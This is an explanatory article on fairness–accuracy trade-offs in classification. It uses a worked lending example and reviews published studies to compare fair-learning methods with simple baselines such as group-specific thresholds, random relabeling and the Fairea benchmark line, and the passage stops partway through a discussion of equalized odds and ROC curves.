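# Fairness-accuracy trade-offs in prediction: when simple baselines match complex fair-learning methods

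## What is compared when a fair-learning method is tested against a simple baseline?

A classifier is a computer model that predicts which of two classes a case belongs to, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a defendant will be back in court within two years. Researchers train classifiers on past records, and the resulting decisions often affect men and women, or different racial groups, unequally. Fair-learning methods are algorithms that reduce those differences, usually by making some rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, equal or nearly equal across groups. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) gathered 341 papers on the subject in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*.

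Equalizing a rate across groups usually reduces accuracy, and new methods are often promoted as losing less accuracy than earlier ones. But there are also very simple ways to equalize a rate. A lender can keep its ordinary model and give each group its own cut-off, or even pick extra people at random. Comparisons between complex methods and these baselines mean little unless we know which rate each method equalizes, how closely it does so, and on whose records.

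### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers first produce a risk score, which is the model's estimate of the probability that a person has the predicted outcome. (In lending the outcome is usually repayment, so a high "risk" score is good news for the applicant.) A threshold then turns the score into a decision. With $R$ for the score, $t$ for the threshold and $\hat{Y}$ for the decision, the rule is

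$$\hat{Y}=1 \text{ if } R \ge t, \qquad \hat{Y}=0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If a bad loan and a missed good customer are equally costly, the sensible threshold is 0.5, which means the lender accepts anyone who is more likely than not to repay.

Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| Score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 10 |
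| 0.4 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 40 |

Suppose also that the scores are right on average, so that 90% of the people with a score of 0.9 repay, and likewise for the other scores. Then 60 people in A and 40 in B would repay. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts 60 people from A and 30 from B, so the acceptance rates are 30 percentage points apart. The lender can expect 76 correct decisions in A: 36 among the 0.9s, 12 among the 0.6s and 28 among the rejected 0.3s. The same sum for B is 18 + 6 + 18 + 36 = 78. Expected accuracy is therefore 154 out of 200, or 77%, and no other rule that uses only these scores and group labels does better.

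### Fairness criteria, and how far a model misses them

Whether those 30 points are a problem depends on the criterion. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions. With $S$ for the group,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=b).$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could meet this condition by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. They also noted that the condition can rule out a perfect prediction. In the example, a lender who knew exactly who would repay would accept 60% of A and 40% of B, and would miss the condition by 20 percentage points.

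Their alternatives bring in the actual outcome $Y$. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=a, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=b, Y=1).$$

Equalized odds, or error rate parity, adds the same requirement for people who would default, so that false positive rates match too:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=a, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=b, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

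The single threshold fails both. It accepts 48 of the 60 future repayers in A (80%) but 24 of the 40 in B (60%). It also accepts 12 of the 40 future defaulters in A (30%) but 6 of the 60 in B (10%).

Real models almost never achieve exact equality, so researchers report a constraint violation, the largest gap between groups in the rate that the constraint is meant to equalize. For equalized odds, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) defines the violation as the largest gap in either true positive rate or false positive rate between any two groups. Here both gaps are 20 points, so the violation is 0.20. A model satisfies an "$r$-relaxed" constraint if its violation is at most $r$.

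Some papers compare each group with the whole population instead of with the other group. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) measures the difference, while *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, reports it as a ratio. The lender above accepts 45% of all applicants, so its demographic parity violation is 0.30 between groups, 0.15 against the population and 0.33 as a ratio. Hort and colleagues found 109 fairness metrics in the 324 papers that ran experiments, and 45% of those papers used only one, so comparing figures from different papers is risky.

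### The methods and the baselines

Fair-learning methods intervene at one of three stages. The first, pre-processing, changes the training data. A well-known example, "massaging", flips the training labels of selected people near the decision boundary until the groups have equal shares of positive labels, then trains an ordinary model on the result.

In-processing methods change the training itself. Agarwal and colleagues treat training as a game between two players. One player sets a penalty for each fairness gap and raises the penalty while the gap persists. The other repeatedly retrains an ordinary classifier on examples reweighted to reflect those penalties. The procedure stops when neither player can gain much by changing strategy, and it returns a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds.

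Post-processing changes a model's decisions without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues gave each group its own threshold on the same score. Equalized odds may require some randomness in the thresholds, because a single cut-off per group cannot always match two error rates across groups at once. The method requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

In-processing is the most common stage. Of the 341 papers that Hort and colleagues collected, 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some papers using more than one.

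The simplest baseline is an unconstrained model, trained only to predict well. It shows how large the gap between groups was, and how accurate the predictions were, before any fairness method was applied. A second baseline uses a different decision threshold for each group. This is itself a fairness method, but it is so simple that a complicated method ought to beat it, though there are theoretical reasons to expect that to be hard. A third option is to reweight the training examples, or to balance the data by over- or undersampling some groups, and then train as usual.

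Random relabeling is cruder. In *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016) take a finished classifier and randomly flip rejected members of the disadvantaged group to "accept", with the probability set so that acceptance rates match in expectation. The result is plainly unfair to individuals, which is partly why they proposed it. Giving everyone the same decision is cruder still, and it automatically satisfies all three criteria.

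Researchers have used some of these baselines far more than others. Among 308 papers with some kind of benchmark, Hort and colleagues counted 254 that compared their method with the unconstrained model, 13 that used a random baseline and 4 that used a constant one. Only 51 of 184 papers that proposed an in-processing method compared it with any post-processing method, and only 16 of 114 pre-processing papers did. Most of these papers therefore did not report whether their more elaborate method was better than adjusting thresholds.

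### The datasets

Nearly all of these experiments use tables in which each row is a person, one column is the outcome and another is the group. Hort and colleagues found that the most common were Adult, used in 77% of the experimental papers, COMPAS (51%) and German Credit (30%). The average paper used fewer than three datasets. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit all have defects directly relevant to fairness results.

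Adult holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data to its source and found that this cut-off sat at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Nearly nine in ten people in those two groups therefore fall below it, which makes their outcomes unusually easy to predict. A standard logistic regression is right 92.7% of the time for women and 85% overall. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with other cut-offs, enforcing parity reduced accuracy considerably more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000, so Adult makes the trade-off look smaller than it would with a more typical income threshold.

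The COMPAS dataset is named after a risk tool that some US courts use. Journalists at ProPublica assembled the records, which cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The outcome column records rearrest, not reoffending, and Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, warn that an algorithm can equalize true positive rates on such labels and still be unfair with respect to actual offending. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that the journalists also mistakenly dropped recently screened people from the two-year file unless they had reoffended. The file therefore has 998 too many repeat offenders, which raised its two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly changes false positive and false negative rates, so it affects comparisons on equalized odds less than those that depend on the base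 rate.

The German Credit dataset describes borrowers at a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. Fabris and colleagues report that one code in the data covers both men who were single and women who were married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex. Many papers have still used sex as the protected group on this dataset, so any gap they closed was not the gap between men and women.

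As a replacement, Ding and colleagues released Folktables, a software package that builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger and ongoing census survey. The table shows the national 2018 version of Folktables' five standard tasks. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees and is usually a strong choice for tabular data.

| Task | What the model predicts | People | Best constant decision | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
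|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year ago | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Employment | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

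On ACSMobility, giving everyone the same answer meets every fairness constraint perfectly and is about two points less accurate than gradient boosting, as the column for constant decisions shows. A fairness method that loses two points there does no better than this constant decision. On ACSEmployment, a constant decision would be almost 22 points less accurate than gradient boosting.

Better data does not help if researchers process it carelessly. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments in 142 papers and found that researchers often delete small minority groups, or merge them into one "other" group, for the convenience of comparing only two groups. For 47 of the experiments, Simson and colleagues could not make even an educated guess at which groups were treated as protected.

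Researchers still use the older datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists Adult, German Credit and COMPAS as the three most used in the literature it covers, and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests on Adult and COMPAS, along with a version of ACSIncome whose cut-off is the median income. Newer work tends to test on a wider range of tasks. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers five Folktables problems, three protected attributes and eight states, and adds twelve tasks from other benchmarks. The choice of dataset matters because the ranking of methods depends on it. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected group, and no method consistently performed best.

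### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose the lender now wants demographic parity. The candidates are the single threshold and three of the simple ways to close the gap.

| Rule | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Acceptance gap | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 30 points | 77% |
| Group-specific thresholds (0.5 for A, 0.4 for B) | 60 | 60 | 0 | 74% |
| Random relabeling in B | 60 | 60 on average | 0 in expectation | about 69% |
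| Reject everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 means accepting the 30 people with that score. Each is 60% likely to default, so accepting one instead of rejecting them loses 0.2 correct decisions on average. Accepting all 30 loses 6, which reduces the total from 154 to 148, or 74% accuracy. Random relabeling also accepts 30 more people, but draws them from all 70 rejected members of B, 40 of whom have a score of only 0.1. Accepting one of those 40 loses 0.8 correct decisions on average. The expected loss is 3/7 × (30 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.8), or about 16 decisions, and accuracy falls to about 69%.

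The lender could also reach parity by rejecting A's 20 applicants with a score of 0.6 and accepting only 10 of B's applicants with a score of 0.4. Accuracy is again exactly 74%. The two policies have the same accuracy and acceptance gap, although this one gives loans to 40 people in each group and the other gives loans to 60.

The lender can also close only part of the gap. Accepting 15 of the applicants in B who scored 0.4 halves the gap to 15 points and gives an accuracy of 75.5%. In this example, each 10-point reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by one point, so the compromises form a straight line from 77% accuracy at a gap of 30 points to 74% at a gap of zero. This line is the fairness-accuracy frontier, which means that no rule based on the same scores is both fairer and more accurate than a rule on the line. Random relabeling and blanket rejection lie below it.

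With real data, researchers trace the frontier by training many models. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues add a fairness penalty to the training objective and gradually increase its weight. At weight zero, the model is unconstrained. As the weight grows, the model approaches a constant prediction, which they call "perfectly fair but trivial". Their "price of fairness" is the error at a given level of fairness divided by the unconstrained model's error. For the lender's error rate, this ratio is 26/23, or about 1.13, at full parity.

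A fair comparison also has to judge both methods by the same fairness criterion. The thresholds that give demographic parity leave B with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 40%, against 80% and 30% in A. The gaps between the groups have shrunk from 20 points to 10 and changed direction, but they remain. A method built for equalized odds could therefore beat these thresholds on equalized odds without being any better at the lender's task.

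Differences in the quality of the underlying models can similarly make a comparison misleading. Suppose a new method starts from better scores, which give 80% accuracy without any constraint, and reaches parity at 76%. That is more accurate than the lender's 74%, but reaching parity lowered accuracy by four points with the new method and only three with thresholds. Cruz and Hardt list comparing methods that use different underlying models as one of two common errors in published comparisons.

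Their other error is to compare methods at different levels of violation. Many pre- and in-processing methods leave part of the gap open, while researchers have usually run post-processing to exact equality, partly because popular software lacked an efficient way to stop earlier. In the lender example, such a comparison would reverse the ranking. If random relabeling stops once the gap is down to 20 points, it accepts only 10 extra people and has an expected accuracy of 74.3%. It then looks more accurate than group-specific thresholds at exact parity, which reach 74%. But if the thresholds also stop at 20 points, they reach 76%.

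## Can a plainly unfair rule score well on fairness and accuracy?

In the lender example, random relabeling reached parity at about 69% accuracy, five points below group-specific thresholds. Fish and colleagues made the same comparison on real records and found that the random rule was competitive with some published fair-learning methods. They concluded that a small acceptance gap and good accuracy together do not show that a classifier is fair.

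### Random flips against published methods

Fish and colleagues started from three ordinary learning algorithms: logistic regression, AdaBoost (a weighted vote of many very simple rules) and the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. Each gives a confidence along with its decision. Their own proposal, the shifted decision boundary, lowers the cut-off for the disadvantaged group until the acceptance gap closes and leaves everyone else's decisions alone. With $c$ for the confidence, which is negative for a rejection, and $\lambda$ for the size of the shift, an applicant is accepted if

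$$c \ge -\lambda \ \text{ (disadvantaged group)}, \qquad c \ge 0 \ \text{ (everyone else)}.$$

The algorithm picks the shift $\lambda$ with the lowest error among those that reach parity. This is a one-sided form of group-specific thresholds, and the lender did the same thing by lowering B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. The shift should reduce accuracy less than random flips do because it changes the decisions with the lowest confidence. On the census data, AdaBoost's mistakes did cluster around zero confidence.

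They also built two deliberately naive baselines, random relabeling and random massaging. If the acceptance rates are $a$ in the advantaged group and $b$ in the other, the flip probability in random relabeling has to be

$$p=\frac{a-b}{1-b},$$

which for the lender is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. Random massaging flips training labels instead. Unlike ordinary massaging, it may choose anyone in the group with a negative label, not just people near the decision boundary.

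The main test used the Adult data, also called Census Income. In this data, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women earn more than $50,000, so random massaging has to give a false "high income" label to about 22% of the lower-earning women. The table compares the results for logistic regression, averaged over ten random splits of the data, with those of two published methods. Learning Fair Representations (2013) re-encodes each record to keep useful information while hiding the person's group. The discrimination-aware decision tree (2010) builds fairness into how the tree learns. The last row follows from the income figures above.

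| Method | Error | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, unconstrained | 14.8% | 0.197 |
| Logistic regression with random relabeling | 20.8% | 0.004 |
| Logistic regression with random massaging | 18.1% | 0.026 |
| Logistic regression with shifted boundary | 18.0% | 0.006 |
| Learning Fair Representations | 23.0% | 0.002 |
| Discrimination-aware decision tree | 16.0% | 0.009 |
| "Under $50,000" for everyone | 23.9% | 0 |

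Random relabeling had an error rate 2.2 percentage points lower than Learning Fair Representations, and both left almost no gap. Learning Fair Representations was less than a point better than giving everyone the same answer. But random relabeling did clearly worse than the decision tree, which also beat the shifted boundary. Fish and colleagues discounted the tree's result somewhat because its gap varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.015. They said their own standard deviations were at least ten times smaller, but their results table gives 0.007 to 0.011 for the shifted boundary.

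A bigger problem with the comparison is that Fish and colleagues could not get the code for the rival methods, so they copied the figures from the original papers. Learning Fair Representations had also tested a plain logistic regression on the census data and reported an error above 20%, while Fish and colleagues' version had an error of 14.8%. This difference of more than five percentage points, on nominally the same model, is over twice the margin by which random relabeling won. Some or all of that margin could come from differences in data preparation or tuning.

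The results on the two other datasets are less clear. On German Credit, with people under 25 as the disadvantaged group, the published method used for comparison was a massaging method with an error of 27.6% and a gap of 0.033. Random relabeling did better on both measures with logistic regression (26.6% and 0.010) and worse on both with a support vector machine (27.8% and 0.073). The dataset has only 1,000 records, and the gap after relabeling had a standard deviation of around 0.06. Fish and colleagues thought the dataset was too small to support a firm conclusion.

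The third dataset, Singles, covers 3,653 unmarried people from a marketing survey, and the task is to predict whether household income exceeds $25,000. Random relabeling widened the gap with all three algorithms, for example from 0.147 to 0.303 with logistic regression. Flips that favored the group already ahead would have roughly this effect, but Fish and colleagues do not explain the result. They write that random relabeling outperforms much of the earlier literature, but their tables support only the narrower claim that it matched or beat two of three published methods in at least some settings.

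### Why random flips cost so little

Random relabeling did well on the census data because it could raise the error only slightly. It closes the gap by changing the decisions for a share $a-b$ of the disadvantaged group, and each change adds at most one error. Overall error therefore rises by at most the group's share of the population times the original gap. Women are 33% of the census data and the gap was 0.197, so the error could rise by at most about 6.5 percentage points. It rose by 6.0 points, so nearly all the changed decisions had been correct before.

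The limit is even lower for a smaller group. If the disadvantaged group were 5% of the population and the gap were 20 points, random relabeling would lower overall accuracy by at most one point, no matter whose labels it changed. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a method treats a small minority.

Random massaging did better than random relabeling, and it is less naive than it sounds, because the false labels work much like a lower threshold for women. Suppose that a woman's chance of a high income, given her record, is $q$. After the random flips, a model that estimates probabilities well and uses sex as an input will estimate her chance as $q+0.22(1-q)$, which reaches 0.5 once $q$ is about 0.36. This lower threshold would explain why the error was so close to that of the shifted boundary, though 0.36 was apparently not low enough to close the whole gap.

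### What the two scores leave out

Random relabeling is unfair because it ignores all differences between rejected people. In the lender example, it accepts about 13 of the 30 people in B with a score of 0.4 and about 17 of the 40 with a score of 0.1. An applicant who narrowly missed the cut-off has the same chance of a loan as one who is 90% likely to default, and two applicants with identical records can get different decisions. Fish and colleagues compare it to closing a gender pay gap by giving raises to a random group of women. The average gap disappears, but a woman whose work had been undervalued is no more likely to get a raise than any other woman.

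Even so, some software offers random flipping as a remedy. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) lists it among mitigation methods and cites a version in the EthicML library designed to achieve perfect demographic parity.

More respectable methods are also partly arbitrary. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that a widely available threshold tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, gave different outputs in otherwise identical runs, because it mixes thresholds at random and the experimenters had not fixed the random seed for that step. The tool is still less arbitrary than random relabeling, because it applies the thresholds to a score and so takes account of how likely each person is to repay.

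Predictions can be arbitrary even without coin flips. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) examines the case where two mitigation methods produce models with the same accuracy and group fairness but different predictions for some individuals, so that someone's outcome depends on which method the developer happened to choose. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) measured the potential for such disagreement. Among models within an error tolerance of 0.02 on German Credit, 12% of individual predictions flipped on average.

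### Resilience to random bias

To separate sensible methods from naive ones, Fish and colleagues proposed a third score, resilience to random bias. The difficulty with real data is that nobody knows which labels are the result of discrimination. Their solution was to add some discrimination themselves and see whether a method could undo it:

1. Take a dataset and treat its labels as correct.
2. Give each person a new attribute by coin flip, and call those with one value the protected group. The attribute has no connection with the outcome.
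3. Within that group, change each positive label to negative with probability $\eta$. They used $\eta=0.2$, so one in five deserving members loses the positive label.
4. Train the method on the altered data.
5. Count how many of the group's members with a positive original label get a positive prediction.

With $l(x)$ for the original label, $h$ for the trained classifier and $b=0$ for the protected group, the score is

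$$\text{RRB}_\eta=P\big(h(x,b)=l(x)\mid b=0,\ l(x)=1\big).$$

On the census data with logistic regression, the unconstrained model scored 46.5%, random relabeling 47.0%, random massaging 42.8% and the shifted boundary 54.0%. AdaBoost gave a similar spread. Across three algorithms and three datasets, the shifted boundary beat random relabeling in eight of nine comparisons.

Outside the census data, though, most of the differences are small. On German Credit, the scores with logistic regression were 86.9% and 85.6%, and with AdaBoost random relabeling was slightly ahead. The one large difference is on Singles, where logistic regression with a shifted boundary scored 86.0% against 32.1%. The 86.0% is probably a copying error, because both it and the acceptance gap printed with it match the AdaBoost entries for German Credit to four decimal places.

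A classifier can also score 100% by accepting everyone, because the score is a true positive rate. Random relabeling can raise the score but not lower it, because it only turns rejections into acceptances. The score is therefore useful only alongside error and the acceptance gap, which is how Fish and colleagues recommend using it.

They call the test a minimum condition, since a method that cannot recover from mild random bias is unlikely to cope with anything worse. The test also suits their own method very well. If a person's true chance of a positive label is $q$, the added discrimination lowers it to $0.8q$, and moving the group's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 exactly cancels the effect. Because the group was chosen by coin flip, the two groups have equal true rates of positive outcomes, so enforcing parity leads to the right threshold. Real discrimination may be concentrated on some members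 of a group, or affect the features as well as the labels, and a uniform shift in the threshold would not undo it.

### Fairea, a minimum standard

Resilience to random bias is meant to improve on the two usual scores. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps those scores and uses a naive rule to set a baseline that fairness methods should beat. The procedure replaces a randomly chosen 10% of an unconstrained model's predictions with one fixed answer, normally the more common outcome in the data, then repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, when everyone gets the same answer. Plotting accuracy against the fairness gap at each step gives a line, and a worthwhile fairness method should be more accurate than the line at the same fairness gap.

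Unlike random relabeling, this procedure pays no attention to group membership. It shrinks the gap only because it gradually discards the model. If $m$ is the share of predictions overwritten, $A$ the model's accuracy and $A_c$ the accuracy of the constant answer, then on average

$$\text{gap}(m)=(1-m)\times\text{gap}(0),\qquad \text{accuracy}(m)=(1-m)A+mA_c.$$

Accuracy and the gap both fall at a constant rate, so the pass mark is a straight line from the unconstrained model to the model that predicts the same outcome for everyone. For the lender, the line runs from 77% accuracy with a 30-point gap to 50% accuracy with no gap.

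A method that improves both accuracy and fairness is a "win-win", and one that worsens both is a "lose-lose". If accuracy rises and fairness worsens, the trade-off is "inverted". The usual aim is to give up some accuracy for fairness, and a method that does this is "good" if it beats the line and "poor" if it does not.

Hort and Zhang's team tested 12 well-known methods this way. According to maxhort, the code repository for the study, they used three types of base model and repeated each experiment on 50 splits of the data. In 15% of cases the method had a worse trade-off than the Fairea line, and in another 34% it reduced accuracy and increased bias. In these cases, nearly half the total, the user would have done better to overwrite predictions at random or to leave the model alone. A method can therefore do worse than the Fairea line, which Defrance and colleagues describe as a "worst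 possible" trade-off.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They tested 17 methods, counting different settings of the same algorithm separately, on eight tasks with seven types of model, and ran each combination 50 times. Overall, 25% of cases were lose-lose. When they used accuracy to measure performance and the average gap in true and false positive rates to measure fairness, only 42% of cases were win-win or good.

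Reweighting, one of the simple baselines, was the most reliable method and beat the line in 77% of cases. A version of calibrated equalized odds, a post-processing method that changes some predictions at random in a way meant to keep the scores calibrated, was the least reliable. It beat the line in 13% of cases and was lose-lose in 68%. Chen and colleagues also measured how far each method was from the line. On that measure, a more elaborate method called Fairway came first most often, though only in 30% of scenarios.

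### What a pass or a fail proves

A method that falls below the line does worse than randomly destroying the model's output, on that dataset and by that measure. This is strong evidence against using it there, but weaker evidence against the method in general, because many failures come from judging a method by a criterion it was not designed for. Chen and colleagues tested reject option classification, which changes decisions near the cut-off in favor of the disadvantaged group. The version tuned for demographic parity was lose-lose in 1.3% of cases when they measured demographic parity, and in 22.6% when they measured the average gap in true and false positive rates.

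Passing the Fairea test proves much less, because a method can pass and still do worse than random relabeling. On the census figures from Fish and colleagues, the Fairea line from their logistic regression to the constant answer has an error of about 23.7% at a gap of 0.004. Random relabeling has an error of 20.8%, so it passes easily and is labeled "good". Learning Fair Representations also passes, by less than a percentage point, although it did worse than random relabeling. In the lender example, a new method that reached parity with 60% accuracy would beat the line by ten points but still be far less accurate than random relabeling (69%) or group-specific thresholds (74%).

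Passing is also harder on some datasets than others. On ACSMobility, where a constant answer is almost as accurate as gradient boosting, a method that halves the gap must lose less than about one point of accuracy to pass. On ACSEmployment, it could lose almost 11 points. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found worse trade-offs on datasets where one outcome dominates. They attribute the pattern to task difficulty, but the pass mark is also stricter on those datasets when performance means accuracy.

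Some criteria have no pass mark. Chen and colleagues could not construct one for equal overall error rates, because giving everyone the same answer does not equalize them. The lender's single threshold produces 24 errors in group A and 22 in group B, a gap of two points. Rejecting everyone produces 60 and 40, which widens the gap to 20 points.

### How recent work uses naive baselines

Researchers still use the Fairea line, and now tend to rank methods by the share of cases in which they beat it. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) compared their new pre-processing method with five others on ten tasks and six types of model. The new method beat the line in 79.9% of cases, against 76.7% for MirrorFair, the strongest competitor, and 61.9% for LTDD, an earlier pre-processing method. Even the best method therefore failed to beat a very low standard in about one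 case in five. The five competitors did not include group-specific thresholds, so the study leaves open whether the new method improves on them.

The simpler version of the new method closely resembles random massaging. It picks random members of the advantaged group who have positive labels in the training data, such as high-earning men, and records them as members of the other group until group and outcome are no longer correlated. Xiao and colleagues report that this version beat the line in 79.2% of cases, almost as often as the version that searches for the best number of records to change. Although it chooses records at random, it did better on this test than several far more elaborate methods.

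*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) also uses a shifted boundary as a naive baseline, comparing MirrorFair with "NaiveBase", which keeps the original decisions for the advantaged group and lowers the other group's threshold until acceptance rates match. NaiveBase had a significantly smaller acceptance gap than MirrorFair in 19 of 32 tasks and a larger one in 4. Its accuracy was significantly lower in 24 tasks and higher in none, so the study drops it as impractical.

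That conclusion does not follow, because the study compares the methods at different levels of fairness violation, which is one of the two errors Cruz and Hardt describe. NaiveBase is designed to reach exact parity, while MirrorFair can stop before the gap is fully closed.

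## Why should group-specific thresholds be hard to beat?

The shifted boundary that Fish and colleagues proposed and the NaiveBase rule are both simple versions of group-specific thresholds. Such rules should do well because, if the scores are the true probabilities, the best pair of thresholds is at least as accurate as any other classifier that satisfies demographic parity, whatever its training method.

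### The result for demographic parity

Write $\eta$ for a person's true probability of repaying, given everything the lender knows about them, including their group. Accepting that person is the correct decision with probability $\eta$, and rejecting them is correct with probability $1-\eta$. Accepting instead of rejecting therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by $2(\eta-0.5)$. Over all applicants,

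$$\text{expected correct decisions}=\sum_{\text{everyone}}(1-\eta_i)\;+\;2\sum_{\text{accepted}}(\eta_i-0.5).$$

The first sum is the result of rejecting everyone, and it is the same for every decision rule. For the lender with 200 applicants, it is 100. The single threshold adds 54, for a total of 154.

Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in both groups. With that rate fixed, suppose a rule accepts an applicant whose probability of repaying is 0.5 and rejects one in the same group whose probability is 0.7. Swapping the two decisions leaves the acceptance rate unchanged and adds 0.4 correct decisions on average. The lender can keep swapping until everyone accepted in the group is at least as likely to repay as everyone rejected, which gives a threshold. The most accurate rule for any acceptance rate therefore has one threshold per group, and the lender only needs to find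 the best rate.

The argument applies however the original rule was produced. A neural network trained against an adversary and a model trained on repaired data both accept some people and reject others, and swaps can improve either one unless it already amounts to a threshold in each group.

The same reasoning shows where the thresholds should be. Suppose the groups make up shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of all applicants. At the best acceptance rate, accepting slightly more people in both groups should gain as much in one as it loses in the other:

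$$p_A\,(t_A-0.5)=p_B\,(0.5-t_B).$$

The thresholds move in opposite directions, and the smaller group's threshold moves further. If B were 10% of applicants and its threshold fell to 0.32, A's would rise only to 0.52. For the lender, whose groups are equally large, the best thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4. Some applicants have exactly those scores, and accepting one more of them from each group doesn't change accuracy, which is why the lender's two parity policies tied at 74%.

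The shifted boundary and NaiveBase don't account for this balance, because they leave the advantaged group's threshold unchanged. On the census data, where women are 33% of the records, the best threshold for men would rise by about half as much as the threshold for women would fall. Both rules are therefore weaker than the best group-specific thresholds, which may partly explain why NaiveBase was less accurate than MirrorFair.

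### Other costs and other error rates

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved the result for courts that decide whom to detain before trial. They measured utility instead of accuracy, adding 1 for each violent crime prevented and subtracting $c$ for each detention. Detention is worthwhile when a defendant's risk exceeds $c$, so $c$ replaces 0.5 and the rest of the argument is the same. They assumed that risk scores vary smoothly. If many people share a score, as with the lender, the rule may require a random choice among those exactly at the threshold.

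Their theorem also covers predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates. A one-for-one swap would change the false positive rate, so the proof has to swap unequal numbers of defendants. Suppose a rule detains some defendants with a 20% risk and releases others in the same group with a 60% risk. Releasing one low-risk defendant removes 0.8 false positives on average, while detaining one high-risk defendant adds only 0.4. The court can release one low-risk defendant and detain two high-risk defendants without changing the false positive rate. It then detains one more person and prevents one more violent crime on average, which is a gain whenever $c$ is below 1. Because these swaps preserve the false positive rate, thresholds are also best when the law or the designer allows a small gap between groups.

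Even the best rule that meets a fairness constraint can lead to more crime than an unconstrained rule. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a risk model on 3,377 defendants from Broward County and compared rules that each detained 30% of them. A single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Compared with that rule, equalizing detention rates with race-specific thresholds raised the estimated violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and equalizing false positive rates raised it by 7%. If the risk scores were correct, no other algorithm using the same information could have met the same constraints with a smaller increase in violent crime.

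Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the same kind of rule in a different way. They combined error and unfairness into one objective, with a weight $\lambda$ on fairness, and solved for the best classifier. When the group label is an input and the criterion is demographic parity, the solution is a constant threshold for each group, and $\lambda$ controls how far apart the thresholds are, so the result describes the whole frontier and not just exact parity. It also suggests training one probability model and then adjusting $\lambda$ without retraining, which takes little compute.

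In their formula for the accuracy lost to fairness, each changed decision loses $2\,|\eta-0.5|$ on average. Thresholds first change the decisions with $\eta$ closest to 0.5, which lose the least accuracy. Random relabeling reduced the lender's accuracy more because it changes decisions regardless of $\eta$ and so loses the average amount on each.

### Equalized odds and the ROC curve

Equalized odds is harder because two rates have to match at once. Hardt and colleagues first showed that a rule still needs only a score and a group label. Any classifier that meets the criterion, however complicated, has an imitation that uses only each applicant's group and true probability of repaying, $\eta$. For each applicant, the imitation picks a random person with the same $\eta$ and group, and copies the decision the classifier would make for that person. People with the same $\eta$ are equally likely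 to repay, so the imitation has the same accuracy and the same error rates in each group. This argument works for every criterion that depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups.

To find the best rule, Hardt and colleagues used the ROC curve, which plots a classifier's true positive rate (vertical axis) against its false positive rate (horizontal axis) as the threshold changes. A very high threshold accepts nobody and gives the point (0, 0), and a very low one accepts everybody and gives (1, 1). A good score bends the curve toward the upper left, where most repayers get loans and few defaulters do.

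Each group has its own curve, and equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. Fixed thresholds can reach only points on the curves, so they meet the criterion only where the curves cross. Often the curves cross only at the two ends, where everyone gets the same decision.

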